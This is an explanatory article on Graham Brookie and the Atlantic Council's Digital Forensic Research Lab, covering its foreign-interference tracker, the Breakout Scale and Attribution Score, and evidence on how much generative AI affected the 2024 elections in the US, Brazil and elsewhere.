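# Graham Brookie and the Digital Forensic Research Lab on AI and election integrity

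## Who is Graham Brookie, and how does his lab study election interference?

Graham Brookie is an American specialist in technology and national security. He runs the technology programs of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, and heads its Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The lab investigates influence operations, which are organised efforts to change what a public believes or how it behaves, often with the source hidden. These operations often target elections. Before the US vote of November 2024, reporters asked Brookie what foreign governments were doing, and his lab kept a public record of accusations of foreign interference.

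Before joining the lab, Brookie held several posts at the White House and the National Security Council, according to his official biography, DFRLab's *Graham Brookie*. His longest was advising the president's chief aide on homeland security and counterterrorism, who also handled cybersecurity. In his last government job he advised on strategic communications, including digital strategy and the public record of Barack Obama's foreign policy. He joined the Atlantic Council in 2017 and became the lab's director when the Council launched it as a center. He now also oversees the GeoTech Center, the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, the Democracy + Tech Initiative and a new program for training and capacity building. Because his job is so broad, other people write much of what the lab publishes, including most of the studies relevant here. Their conclusions can be attributed to him only where he states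 them himself.

### Working from open sources

Open-source investigation uses material that anyone could in principle obtain, such as posts, account histories, satellite images and website registrations. For example, matching a soldier's photograph to a landmark can contradict a government's denial, and any reader can repeat the match. The lab began when its founders set out in 2016 to prove by these methods that Russia was present in eastern Ukraine, according to DFRLab's *Who we are*. Atlantic Council's *Digital Forensic Research Lab* reports more than 1,000 investigations since then. DFRLab says it also trains investigators, sets research standards and drafts policy recommendations. It was a founding partner of the Election Integrity Partnership, according to Tech Policy Press' *Graham Brookie*, and its *Elections coverage* includes votes in Moldova and Canada.

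A 2024 case shows that the lab's method can uncover a campaign but may need outside help to identify who is behind it. In DFRLab's *FIMI 101*, a primer on foreign manipulation, the lab's Dina Sadek recounts how the lab and other research groups found at least 130 fake accounts on X, many posing as Americans and as people of colour. The accounts targeted members of Congress with allegations against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Meta later found the same campaign on its own platforms and traced it to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm. *The New York Times* then confirmed that an Israeli government ministry had hired the firm.

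Naming the actor behind an operation is called attribution. Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022) write in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* that mistakes in attribution can lead platforms to silence real people mistaken for fakes and governments to impose sanctions on a false premise, and that a wrong accusation before a vote can shift the debate or weaken trust in the result. They also report a 2020 survey of the field in which a third of respondents named the lack of shared standards as an important concern.

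### Where influence ends and interference begins

The field also has no agreed vocabulary, and "influence" and "interference" cause the most confusion. Brookie distinguished them on *PBS NewsHour* on 23 October 2024, in an interview that Bennett, Sagalyn and Taraporevala published as *Intelligence officials warn foreign adversaries determined to undermine election trust*. He said influence operations aim at public opinion, while interference operations aim to get people "to do an action", such as committing political violence or disrupting voting. The distinction is clearest in those examples. It is a little unclear elsewhere, because he also counted changing the public's "behavior" as influence, and behaviour includes casting a ballot or staying at home.

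His lab's own database of accusations, the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker, uses a different test to separate interference from influence, based on how the activity is carried out. DFRLab takes its definition from the Australian government, which describes interference as foreign activity that is "coercive, corrupting, deceptive, or clandestine", while lobbying and public diplomacy count as influence. The current version of the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Defining foreign interference* expresses the same idea in plainer words and adds that the department is not concerned with open and respectful influence.

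If a foreign agency runs two hundred sockpuppets (accounts under false identities) that praise one Senate candidate but don't ask anyone to do anything, that is influence in Brookie's usage. Under the tracker's definition, it is interference from the first post because the accounts deceive. If a foreign president openly urges Americans on television to blockade polling stations, that is interference under Brookie's distinction, but it fits the Australian wording badly because nothing about it is hidden or dishonest.

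US intelligence agencies use yet another definition. The Foreign Malign Influence Center's *FMI Primer* (2024) limits "election interference" to efforts to degrade or disrupt the country's ability to hold an election, and classifies attempts to sway the outcome or undermine confidence in it as influence. Protect Democracy's *Foreign interference in American elections, explained* (2026) is about as narrow, defining interference as tampering with the count or keeping election officials from doing their jobs. Because the definitions differ, the primer and the lab's first tracker can both be right about the 2020 election, even though the primer states that foreign governments did not attempt to interfere in it and the tracker opened with 65 cases of alleged foreign interference.

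A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video of a person or event, made or altered with AI. A cheapfake deceives by simpler means such as staging, editing or a false caption. When asked about a fabricated video that smeared Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, Brookie called it a cheapfake. His reasons concerned the video's content much more than the software. The clip attached a false story to a real person's identity, which took some research and gave it "just enough truth to be believable".

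The deception can come from foreign actors (governments and groups abroad, and their proxies) or domestic ones (a country's own politicians, activists and ordinary users). In practice the two mix. The Foreign Malign Influence Center notes that foreign operators pass their material through Americans, only some of whom know what they are spreading.

### The 2024 tracker

The lab released the 2024 tracker, with more than 40 cases, on the day of Brookie's PBS interview. Brookie and his colleague Emerson Brooking had directed the original tracker, which the lab introduced in *Making sense of foreign interference claims* (2020). For 2024, Max Rizzuto, Dina Sadek and Meredith Furbish did the research and technical work, and Brooking supervised. Each entry records an attribution, which is a public accusation against a foreign actor and is not necessarily true.

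The lab includes an accusation only if it meets three criteria. First, it must concern interference by primarily digital means, including disinformation, media manipulation and hacking. The lab excludes the daily output of state media such as RT or Xinhua because it would overwhelm the other cases. Second, the case must be novel, meaning a fresh allegation or new evidence that a foreign actor has revived an old campaign. The exception is a claim by a current or former president, which counts as newsworthy whatever the evidence. An article by a mid-level official is included only if it contains something previously undisclosed. Third, the case must bear on the 2024 US election, by seeking to affect how people vote, denigrate a candidate or influence a political issue relevant to the contest. The period covered runs from the November 2022 midterms to November 2024.

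So the tests let weak claims in on purpose, and the lab sorts them afterwards with two separate measures.

The Breakout Scale grades how far an operation has travelled. Ben Nimmo, a former fellow of the lab, proposed it in 2020 in *The Breakout Scale*, because outside researchers rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve and so cannot say whether it worked. They can see where it has spread. The six categories are:

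1. The material stays on one platform, in the community where it started.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its starting point on any of them.
3. It spreads among communities on several platforms, but mainstream media do not pick it up.
4. Mainstream media report it.
5. A celebrity or other prominent figure amplifies it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it contains a call for violence.

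Category Six is the only category on the scale that relates to Brookie's idea of interference, though the connection is odd. As the category is worded, a call for violence qualifies even if hardly anyone has seen it.

The Attribution Score grades the accusation against eighteen statements: five on the accuser's credibility, three on objectivity, five on evidence and five on transparency. Each statement that applies earns one point. When the lab introduced the score in 2020, it advised readers to treat a score of 15 or more as especially reliable and to scrutinise anything at 6 or below.

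### An invented case, scored

The following case is invented. Two weeks before the election, an anonymous account posts a staged clip that appears to show a county worker shredding postal ballots. For a day it circulates only among the account's followers, who all share the same politics, so it is in Category One. It moves to Category Two when other communities on the platform find it, and to Category Three when users copy it to two more platforms, where it spreads again. A national broadcaster then runs an item on the clip, which puts it in Category Four even if the item debunks it, because the scale's wording makes no exception for debunking. When the state election board orders a review of the county's ballot handling, the case reaches Category Six. It skips Category Five because no celebrity was involved.

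Meanwhile an adviser to one of the candidates tells reporters that Russia made the clip, calls it an act of war and offers nothing further. Some weeks later the platform where it started publishes an investigation, with account data, that also names a Russian operator. The two accusations concern the same clip in the same category. They might score like this:

| Group | Statement, in brief | Campaign adviser | Platform |
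|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Has no direct financial interest in the finding | 1 | 0 |
| | Has varied and transparent funding | 1 | 1 |
| | Does not strongly endorse an ideology | 0 | 1 |
| | Has no tie to a political campaign | 0 | 1 |
| | Has not promoted false information before | 1 | 1 |
| Objectivity | Avoids biased or emotive wording | 0 | 1 |
| | Carries an accurate headline | 1 | 1 |
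| | Keeps fact apart from argument | 0 | 1 |
| Evidence | Shows the methods, tactics and platforms | 0 | 1 |
| | Puts engagement and impact in context | 0 | 1 |
| | Names the actors and states | 1 | 1 |
| | Explains the operation's goal | 0 | 1 |
| | Uses information only this source could obtain | 0 | 1 |
| Transparency | Gives a dataset or archived links | 0 | 1 |
| | Explains its method | 0 | 1 |
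| | Allows others to replicate it from open sources | 0 | 0 |
| | Admits its limits | 0 | 1 |
| | Has independent corroboration | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5** | **15** |

The adviser may be right about Russia. A score of five means only that the public has been given almost no reason to believe the claim. Similarly, two of the accusations in the 2020 data with the greatest effect on US news were also among the least transparent. One was a vague report that Russia was trying to help Bernie Sanders's campaign, and the other was a claim by unnamed officials that foreign adversaries had infiltrated the George Floyd protests.

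The scoring has weaknesses. All eighteen statements count equally, so a nonpartisan institute with open finances and a sober prose style can score eight points for credibility and objectivity before producing any evidence, which is enough to put it above the lab's warning line. Two of the statements also conflict, because an accuser can earn a point under one for information that only it could have, such as classified intelligence, and under the other for findings that outsiders can replicate from open sources. The four subtotals are therefore more useful to readers than the total. The lab's own role also matters, because it wrote the test, applies it, and makes the same kind of attributions itself.

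### Voters, and Americans who deceive Americans

Neither measure shows whether any voter changed their mind or behaviour. Nimmo designed his scale that way, and Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the scale suits campaigns that aim to go viral but fits poorly when fake personas build relationships inside a community, which AI makes cheaper.

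Researchers can measure more than how far a false story spreads, but doing so takes a lot of work and still doesn't show whether people believed it. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University described one attempt in an interview published by Jackson and Hendrix (2026) as *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. They followed eleven false stories that a Russian campaign had planted about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and tracked each by a distinctive word. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and a yacht together before the yacht story appeared, for example, so they could measure how much the share of X posts about him containing "yacht" rose afterward. On average, a planted story made up about 8% of all talk about him in the following week. Linvill thinks that changing the conversation can matter as much as changing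 minds, because policymakers take the talk for public opinion. Brookie has been more guarded about effects. "The specter of foreign influence is sometimes a lot greater than the impact", he told PBS. In Atlantic Council's *Five big questions as America votes* (2020), he had called that specter a success in itself for those who want to sow discord, and urged readers to stay sceptical of foreign-influence claims that lack evidence.

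The tracker also leaves out deception by Americans, which Brookie has more than once described as the bigger problem. In 2018 he told *The Washington Post* that domestic disinformation was "much larger" in scale and scope than any foreign operation, as recorded in the Atlantic Council's *Graham Brookie Quoted in Washington Post on Americans Peddling Disinformation* (2018). Two years later, Brookie and Kann (2020) again judged domestic sources the greater threat in *Here's what foreign interference in the 2020 election actually looked like*. The tracker cannot test that judgement because it records only allegations of foreign interference. The fabricated ballot clip would have no entry if nobody had blamed Russia for it, even though a state election board acted on it.

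## What was generative AI expected to do to the 2024 elections?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It became widely known with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and a year later many researchers and journalists expected it to fill the coming elections with convincing lies. "I expect a tsunami of misinformation," Oren Etzioni, an AI expert and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press in a December 2023 article. He admitted that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. He imagined fake footage of a candidate on the way to hospital, a run on the banks, and bombings that never happened. In April 2024 *The Washington Post* warned in a headline that deepfakes threatened "to upend global elections". Six weeks before the US vote, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would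 use AI to spread misleading information, according to Brookings' *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* (2025).

Some forecasters expected less. Protect Democracy's *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* (2023) argued that AI would escalate old threats but was unlikely to add new kinds. It gave the example of a past governor's race in Kentucky, when a Twitter user posted about shredding a box of Republican ballots. The claim circulated widely but had no picture, and its impact was limited. Protect Democracy left open whether a realistic synthetic photograph would have changed that.

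Most forecasters agreed that the cost of influence operations would fall. In Tuquero's (2023) article *How generative AI could help foreign adversaries influence U.S. elections*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said that a few people might now do work that once took a team of 40. Kenton Thibaut, who studies China at DFRLab, said in the same article that Chinese operators were moving from generic propaganda to messages tailored to local audiences, and that AI could also help them translate faster.

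### Brookie's own forecasts

Brookie himself seems to have forecast little about AI and the 2024 elections. His comment in the Atlantic Council's *What does Biden's new executive order mean for the future of AI?* was about the government's own use of AI. He also spoke on the Atlantic Council panel *Elections everywhere all at once*, where speakers discussed AI as one of the risks to that year's elections.

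Brookie came closest to a prediction in *US catches Russia red-handed attempting to manipulate 2024 presidential election*, which he wrote with Dina Sadek for DFRLab in September 2024. US prosecutors had just disclosed that a Russian operation used generative AI to write articles for fake American news sites. Sadek and Brookie commented that the technology could make content "more culturally attuned or engageable" and do so more quickly, but they didn't forecast that the content would work. They then quoted OpenAI's assessment that its services had not meaningfully increased the audience of such operations. In October, Brookie told Bennett and colleagues that he expected possible "October surprises" from Russia, Iran and China, but he didn't mention AI.

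### The lab's survey of experts

Two former investigators for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack wrote the lab's main forecast, *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024). They wanted to learn which AI threats experts took seriously, and why. The lab interviewed nine people from philanthropy, technology, academia, advocacy groups and political campaigns. It then surveyed a wider group, asking them to rate hypothetical scenarios by likelihood and potential impact, which together make up risk. On 31 January 2024, many of the respondents debated the scenarios in focus groups at an expert forum, under a rule that kept their names out of the published work.

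No threat was rated both highly likely and highly damaging. Three were rated highly likely but only moderately damaging: AI-written pink slime (low-quality partisan or clickbait sites that pose as news outlets), a deepfake released late in the campaign, and fabricated evidence of election fraud. Jackson and Conroy added that several moderate threats together might do more harm than expected from their separate ratings.

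The ratings reflect early expert opinion. The lab published them on 17 October 2024, some nine months after gathering most of the expert views, although it updated the surrounding text with events up to September. The text gives neither the number of respondents nor any numerical scores, so a reader can't tell how many people's views a "high" rating reflects or how far they disagreed. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the ratings.

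### Faked candidates

Many participants doubted that a deepfake of a presidential candidate would have much effect. They expected national media, where many swing voters still get their news, to debunk it quickly. A fake also doesn't have to be well made to spread. A video crudely altered without generative AI to make Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, appear drunk had already circulated on social media. Jackson and Conroy suggest that deceptive material often gives people a way to repeat what they already believe more than it changes their minds.

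Audio worried them more. A convincing voice clone needs only a few minutes of real recordings and costs pennies, and listeners have fewer clues than viewers for spotting a fake. Days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, users had shared synthetic recordings of a liberal candidate apparently planning to rig the vote and raise the price of beer. Fact-checkers rushed to expose the clips, but people kept sharing them as real.

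The argument about quick debunking is also weaker for races further down the ballot. The number of journalists in the United States has been falling since the 1980s, and a county race may have no reporter to check a recording. Wirtschafter had made the same point to Tuquero a year earlier.

AI-made fakes had already harmed women running for office. Someone circulated AI-made sexual imagery of Cara Hunter, a member of Northern Ireland's legislature, during her 2022 campaign, and women standing in Bangladesh's 2024 election faced the same treatment. Such a fake can hurt its victim even if no voter changes sides, so a measure of electoral impact may miss the damage.

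Participants also saw a risk in automated detection tools, which some described as "less accurate than a coin flip". A platform that relied on them could take down a genuine recording and start a fight over censorship, like the one that followed when platforms restricted a story about the laptop of Hunter Biden, the president's son.

### Cheap to make, hard to distribute

Text got less public attention than video, but two of the larger fears were about text. One was pink slime. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had documented dozens of clickbait pages made with generative AI, and some Russian operators had mistakenly left chatbot prompts in their published copy. The other was astroturfing, the staging of a fake grassroots movement. Operators could already buy thousands of bot accounts for very little, but the bots were repetitive and couldn't hold a conversation. A language model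 could give each bot its own wording and let it converse. In 2023, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, had called this the "most concerning" change that generative AI might bring to social media manipulation.

Participants disputed both fears, arguing that reaching people had always been harder than producing messages because attention is limited. Mass political texting was widely considered a success in 2020, but by 2024 people received so many texts that they treated them as spam. Most recipients hang up on automated calls. "Unless AI can pretend to be your brother, the call doesn't matter," one interviewee said. Jackson and Conroy also cite a 2023 article in the *Harvard Misinformation Review* arguing that a larger supply of falsehoods has little effect unless they are also widely distributed.

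Some invented numbers show how far this argument goes. Suppose a voter receives ten political texts a day, two of them from one campaign, and opens five at random. The campaign can expect one reading. If it uses AI to send ten texts while its rivals carry on as before, eighteen arrive and it can expect nearly three readings. Once the rivals also multiply their output by five, fifty texts arrive and the campaign is back to one. Extra volume therefore helps a sender who moves first, for as long as the others lag behind, and does little once everybody has the same tools. (Real voters may also respond to a fuller inbox by opening less of it.)

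Emergencies, the experts' main exception, fit this pattern. Rumours get a head start because reliable reporting takes time, and AI lengthens that head start. One interviewee asked colleagues to imagine the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 with AI tools in circulation. A false story wouldn't need a large audience, because mobilising a few armed militia members would be enough.

Respondents disagreed about how much AI would help voter suppression, which is close to what Brookie calls interference because it aims to stop people from voting. One thought AI would make deceptive messages "one hundred times more believable". Another called its role "minimal", since a hundred office workers in Russia or China could run the same operation by hand. Writing many short texts was never hard, but AI might matter more in minority languages, where officials and platforms are slower to notice a campaign,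 or if someone faked pictures of violence at particular polling stations. The faked Biden call to New Hampshire voters in January 2024 showed that someone was willing to use AI for voter suppression.

### Could AI change a voter's mind?

Those who feared AI persuasion thought AI could aim messages at ever narrower groups, phrase them in ways that a given community finds credible, or otherwise optimise them beyond what human writers can do. Interviewees who worked on campaigns were keen on the narrower targeting because it would save them a great deal of labour. The sceptics answered that studies of targeted political advertising had produced mixed results and that people worry too much about any single message in a saturated campaign. But even they had to allow that persuasion could matter in close races, which one interviewee said are decided by "a stadium full of people".

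Jackson and Conroy cited a study of headlines. Those written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did slightly worse on average than human ones, but did as well when people lightly edited them. Jackson and Conroy concluded that AI tools offered faster production "rather than a giant leap in persuasive power", and warned that newer models might change this.

Newer models did change voters' preferences, at least in conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 vote. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition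 voters by around 10 points.

Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and well-chosen instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The set-up most optimised for persuasion shifted opinion by about 16 points on average. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little, which supports the lab's sceptics about targeting. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

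The headline study was therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot can affect a willing listener. The argument about distribution holds up better, because the researchers recruited people who agreed to sit through a political conversation, and few voters would seek one out. Campaigns are now trying to bring these conversations to voters. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) describes campaigns' growing use of chatbots and warns that the chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse.

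### Hacking and violence

One interviewee said in January 2024 that cyberattacks deserved far more attention than they were getting. The survey presented a scenario in which attackers use AI to flood a voter-registration site with varied fake applications until it fails. Many respondents replied that such attacks are easy without AI and that officials know how to handle them, for instance by checking timestamps and matching applicants to government records. The variety of systems across the fifty states also gives some protection. Brookie made the same point when he told Bennett and colleagues that American voting infrastructure was safe partly because it was "very diffuse".

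Jackson and Conroy also reported early research in which AI helped hackers impersonate colleagues but gave them no substantial advantage over existing tools in finding or exploiting weaknesses. The latter finding was out of date by 2026, because AI models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Even a failed or trivial attack could do harm by making voters believe that an election was compromised, whether or not it was. This is known as perception hacking. The experts came close to consensus that a successful attack on election infrastructure would damage public confidence even if it didn't affect any votes. A voter who hears that attackers took down an election board's website may assume that they also reached the voting machines, although the two are separate systems and some machines never connect to the internet.

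The ratings on political violence are the hardest to interpret. Most respondents thought it highly likely that falsehoods spread by AI would contribute to election violence in 2024, and they were fairly confident about it. Jackson and Conroy call the possible impact catastrophic, yet their overall assessment identifies no threat as both likely and severe. The assessment also draws on interviews, focus groups and published research, which may account for the difference, but Jackson and Conroy don't explain it. Their main qualification is that the January 6 attack followed months of repeated false claims about fraud that nobody needed AI to produce. One participant wondered whether the country had already reached "the outer limit of conspiracy theories", in which case more falsehoods would add little.

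### Loss of trust and the liar's dividend

The experts agreed most widely on a slower danger, that many people may stop trying to sort true from false if it becomes "too cognitively laborious", as a focus-group member put it. Jackson and Conroy compared the risk from AI to a cancer rather than a heart attack.

Public alarm could make this worse. Josh Goldstein, a Georgetown University researcher whom they quote, warned that telling people deepfake campaigns are bound to succeed may undermine trust in democratic systems. Alarm also makes it easier for public figures to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, because people know that software can fake anything. The advantage a public figure gains by doing this is called the liar's dividend, and it is available even when no one has made a deepfake, as long as the audience has heard of them.

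In August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris had "A.I.'d" a picture of the crowd waiting at her plane and that the people in it "DIDN'T EXIST". Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own photographs. The side of the plane showed no reflection of the crowd because it was angled away from them, but users who backed Trump's claim cited the missing reflection as evidence. Jackson and Conroy consider the case slightly unusual because Trump was denying a rival's popularity, whereas people more often use the liar's dividend to escape blame. For example, Roger Stone, a political operative allied with Trump, has insisted that a potentially incriminating recording of his voice is an AI forgery. During Argentina's 2023 election, candidates dismissed authentic videos as deepfakes, and there were also claims that deepfakes were real.

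## What did Brookie and the lab observe in 2024, and has it held since?

Six days after the lab published its experts' ratings, Bennett and colleagues asked Graham Brookie in a PBS interview which candidate Russia, China and Iran each preferred. He answered by describing how they work. He said all three use divisive issues to push Americans further apart. In his account, Russia draws on a detailed understanding of American society, while China typically tries to show the United States as a force for ill in the world and itself as a force for good. Iran, he said, is more of a spoiler and more willing to cross from influence into interference.

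Brookie also agreed that US officials saw no sign of plans for a significant attack on election infrastructure, which he called "safe and secure". He seems to have been right, since the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said after the vote that it had no evidence of malicious activity with a material impact on that infrastructure. The kind of interference he warned about did occur, in a crude form. On election day, hoax bomb threats briefly emptied polling places in Georgia, and the FBI said many of the threats made across several states appeared to come from Russian email domains.

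### Was the Walz video a deepfake?

In the four-minute video that PBS asked Brookie about, a man calling himself Matthew Metro accuses Tim Walz of assaulting him at a Minnesota high school in 1997. *The Washington Post* found the real Matthew Metro, who had attended the school, and he said he was not the man on screen and had never met Walz. Brookie considered the clip a cheapfake and "not necessarily a sophisticated deepfake."

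Specialists disagreed about whether the video was AI-generated. Payne (2024), in *AI-Generated Video Does NOT Provide Authentic Claim About Purported Sexual Assault Allegation*, reported for the fact-checking site Lead Stories that several detection tools had rated it as AI-generated. Williams (2024), in *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, asked two academics. Andrew Lensen of Victoria University in Wellington thought it was probably a deepfake, because the man's upper and lower teeth merge in some frames and his eyebrows move out of step with his speech, but he said the low resolution made it hard to be sure. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, ran the clip through models trained to distinguish real voices, faces and mouth movements from synthetic ones. He found slight signs of AI in the audio and none in the face or lips, and thought an impersonator was more likely.

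So Brookie's label has respectable support, but nobody has settled whether it is right. Automated detectors are weak evidence, as the lab's own experts had complained, though Farid's tests at least separated the voice from the face. Whether the label is right may not matter much to the video's effect, since the borrowed identity would have worked just as well with an actor. The group behind the clip, a Russia-linked operation that researchers call Storm-1516, had already used an actor in a false story that Kamala Harris had injured someone in a hit-and-run. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network creates fake content to smear Harris campaign*, the group invented a San Francisco news site to carry the story. Microsoft identified the woman who played the victim as an actor, and posts citing the story drew millions of views.

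### Sockpuppets and cloned news sites

At its launch, the lab's tracker held more than 40 accusations of foreign interference, and DFRLab reported that about half involved sockpuppets. Almost half of the accusations came from US government bodies, including periodic warnings from the intelligence agencies and actions by the Justice Department. American social media companies tended to show more evidence than the government did, because officials sometimes relied on confidential material. The cases included Iranian hacking aimed at presidential campaigns, Chinese fake accounts that targeted local elections, and Indian operators who harassed critics in the United States.

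By January 2025 the count had passed 75. Some of that growth may have come from people making accusations more readily in the last weeks of a campaign, so it is a poor measure of the amount of foreign activity. The launch findings don't count the cases that used AI, but they show that fake accounts, which are much older than ChatGPT, were the most common method.

One of the best-known operations in the tracker is Doppelganger, a Russian network that imitated real news outlets. Its operators registered web addresses similar to those of papers such as *The Washington Post*, copied the page design and filled the copies with their own articles. They used advertisements and sockpuppet accounts to attract readers. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that people linked to Doppelganger had used its models to translate and edit articles, write headlines and produce comments in several languages. When the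 Justice Department seized 32 of the network's domains that September, it said the operators had also used AI tools to help make some of the advertisements. The network didn't need generative AI to copy websites or register lookalike addresses, and it still depended on readers clicking its links.

US intelligence agencies reached a similar judgement about foreign operations in general. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of these operations but had not revolutionised them. Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, though the amount it had released varied. Iran used AI to write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish. Pro-China accounts used AI-generated newsreaders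 and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, but the agencies did not think China was trying to change the result. They said the danger depended on whether foreign actors could get round the restrictions on AI tools without being caught, build good models of their own, and get the material to the right people.

### Fakes abroad

The lab's most detailed evidence on AI comes from Brazil, which held local elections in October 2024. Its electoral court had required campaigns to label AI-made material and banned them from using deepfakes to harm or favour a candidate. Candidates whose campaigns broke the ban could lose their registration.

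Deepfakes still circulated. In DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024), Beatriz Farrugia counted 78 confirmed or alleged cases between May and the runoff. In 27 cases, the material accused a candidate of a crime or other misconduct. Ten imitated journalists or news programmes, and one of these was a genuine television report on corruption, altered to accuse a different town's government of stealing education money. Eight gave false information about matters such as rally dates or how to fill in a ballot. Five female candidates reported fake nude images of themselves. WhatsApp, where outsiders can see little, was the main channel, with 25 cases.

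The national effect still looks small. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024) says the harmful deepfakes had limited spread and impact. The Brazilian Report, a news outlet, cites a Getulio Vargas Foundation study that found most of the AI content that caught on was satirical and easy to recognise.

In South Africa, the best-known fake showed Donald Trump endorsing uMkhonto weSizwe, the new party of former president Jacob Zuma. The news agency AFP traced the clip to an altered 2017 NBC interview, according to CIPESA's *Disinformation and Electoral Integrity in South Africa’s 2024 Polls*. The German broadcaster DW reports that it was the most-shared piece of AI content in the election.

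In the European votes that the lab watched most closely, methods other than AI mattered more. Andy Carvin describes these votes in DFRLab's *A look back at 2024*, published in January 2025. Moldova's pro-Western side won despite an enormous Russian influence effort. In Georgia, both the ruling party and Russia ran influence operations. In Romania, an organised campaign on Telegram preceded the sudden rise on TikTok of Călin Georgescu, a little-known presidential candidate, and the constitutional court then annulled the first round. Carvin doesn't mention AI in his account of the Romanian influence campaign.

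### The verdict that AI's role was "overstated"

Carvin gave the lab's published judgement that talk of AI seriously undermining elections around the world had, "to date", been overstated. The lab had seen cases in Europe, South Africa and Brazil, but they "didn't move the needle" in the ways some observers had feared. Brookie's closest remark was that the spectre of foreign influence is sometimes greater than its impact, but he was talking about foreign influence of every kind. He had just noted that foreign governments "haven't always been successful" when they try to get Americans to do something.

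The fullest support for Carvin came six months later, when Simon and Altay (2025) gathered counts from many countries in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers had examined on its platforms during the 2024 elections. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found AI in about 6% of the examples it collected, and found pictures and quotations taken out of context far more often.

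Simon and Altay also explain why a large number of fakes would have had little effect. Most people get political news from a few sources they already trust, and those who consume a lot of false stories tend to seek them out. The internet has long had enough false stories to meet that demand. Ordinary campaigning rarely persuades people either. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

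Their evidence is good on how common detectable AI fakes were, but weaker on what effects the fakes had. A count of fact-checked items leaves out whatever fact-checkers never saw, and it gives equal weight to a clip that ruined one candidate and a clip that nobody believed. Simon and Altay accept part of this criticism. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones, and they ask for much better data.

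The lab's Brazilian study shows how a harmful fake could escape notice. Farrugia's team had no reliable way to scan platforms for synthetic media, so they searched for posts and reports containing the words "deepfake" or "artificial intelligence". This method finds a fake only after somebody has called it one, so it would miss a recording that fooled everyone who heard it. It can also pick up things that people wrongly call deepfakes. One judge ordered a candidate to take down a "deepfake" of two opponents dressed as clowns, and a second judge found that it was "a crude montage". Before the vote, the lab had warned in *The challenges of identifying deepfakes ahead of the 2024 Brazil election* (2024) that the spread of deepfakes would be hard to measure.

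Averages over a whole country can also hide local damage. The 78 Brazilian cases came from 67 of the 5,568 municipalities that voted, or just over 1%. That share looks trivial nationally, but it doesn't show how much AI affected the race in any of the 67. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the polls would probably have shown it. This is a fair argument for a presidential election, but few small towns have polls good enough to detect such an effect.

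In Fortaleza, one of Brazil's largest cities, a recording circulated in which the mayoral candidate André Fernandes seemed to discuss paying pastors and community leaders for votes. Fernandes called it a deepfake and blamed his opponent, Evandro Leitão, without offering proof. Fact-checkers sent the audio to experts and ran it through detection tools, but the results were inconclusive, and the question may never be settled. Leitão won the runoff by less than one percentage point. Fernandes may have lost because of a fake recording, or he may have kept some votes by calling a genuine one a deepfake. Without knowing whether the recording was real, a researcher can't tell which of these effects to measure.

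Studies of private messaging are also less reassuring. Simon and Altay cite research that found little AI content in South Africa's election, most of it poorly made. Gondwe (2025) analysed 22,384 messages from 47 politically active WhatsApp groups for *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections* and found that deepfakes helped false stories to spread there. The two findings can both be true, since rare material can matter inside the groups that share it. But Gondwe chose groups that were already political, and the spread of false stories within them doesn't establish that anyone voted differently.

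The lab's experts had feared a loss of trust over years, which is even harder to test. Simon and Altay found little evidence that AI had made people doubt information in general, but one election cycle is too short to confirm or dismiss that fear. The fake nude images in Brazil harmed the people they depicted, whatever the election result. Carvin's verdict therefore holds up well for national results in 2024, but much less well for local races and for the people in the fakes.

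### What has changed since 2024

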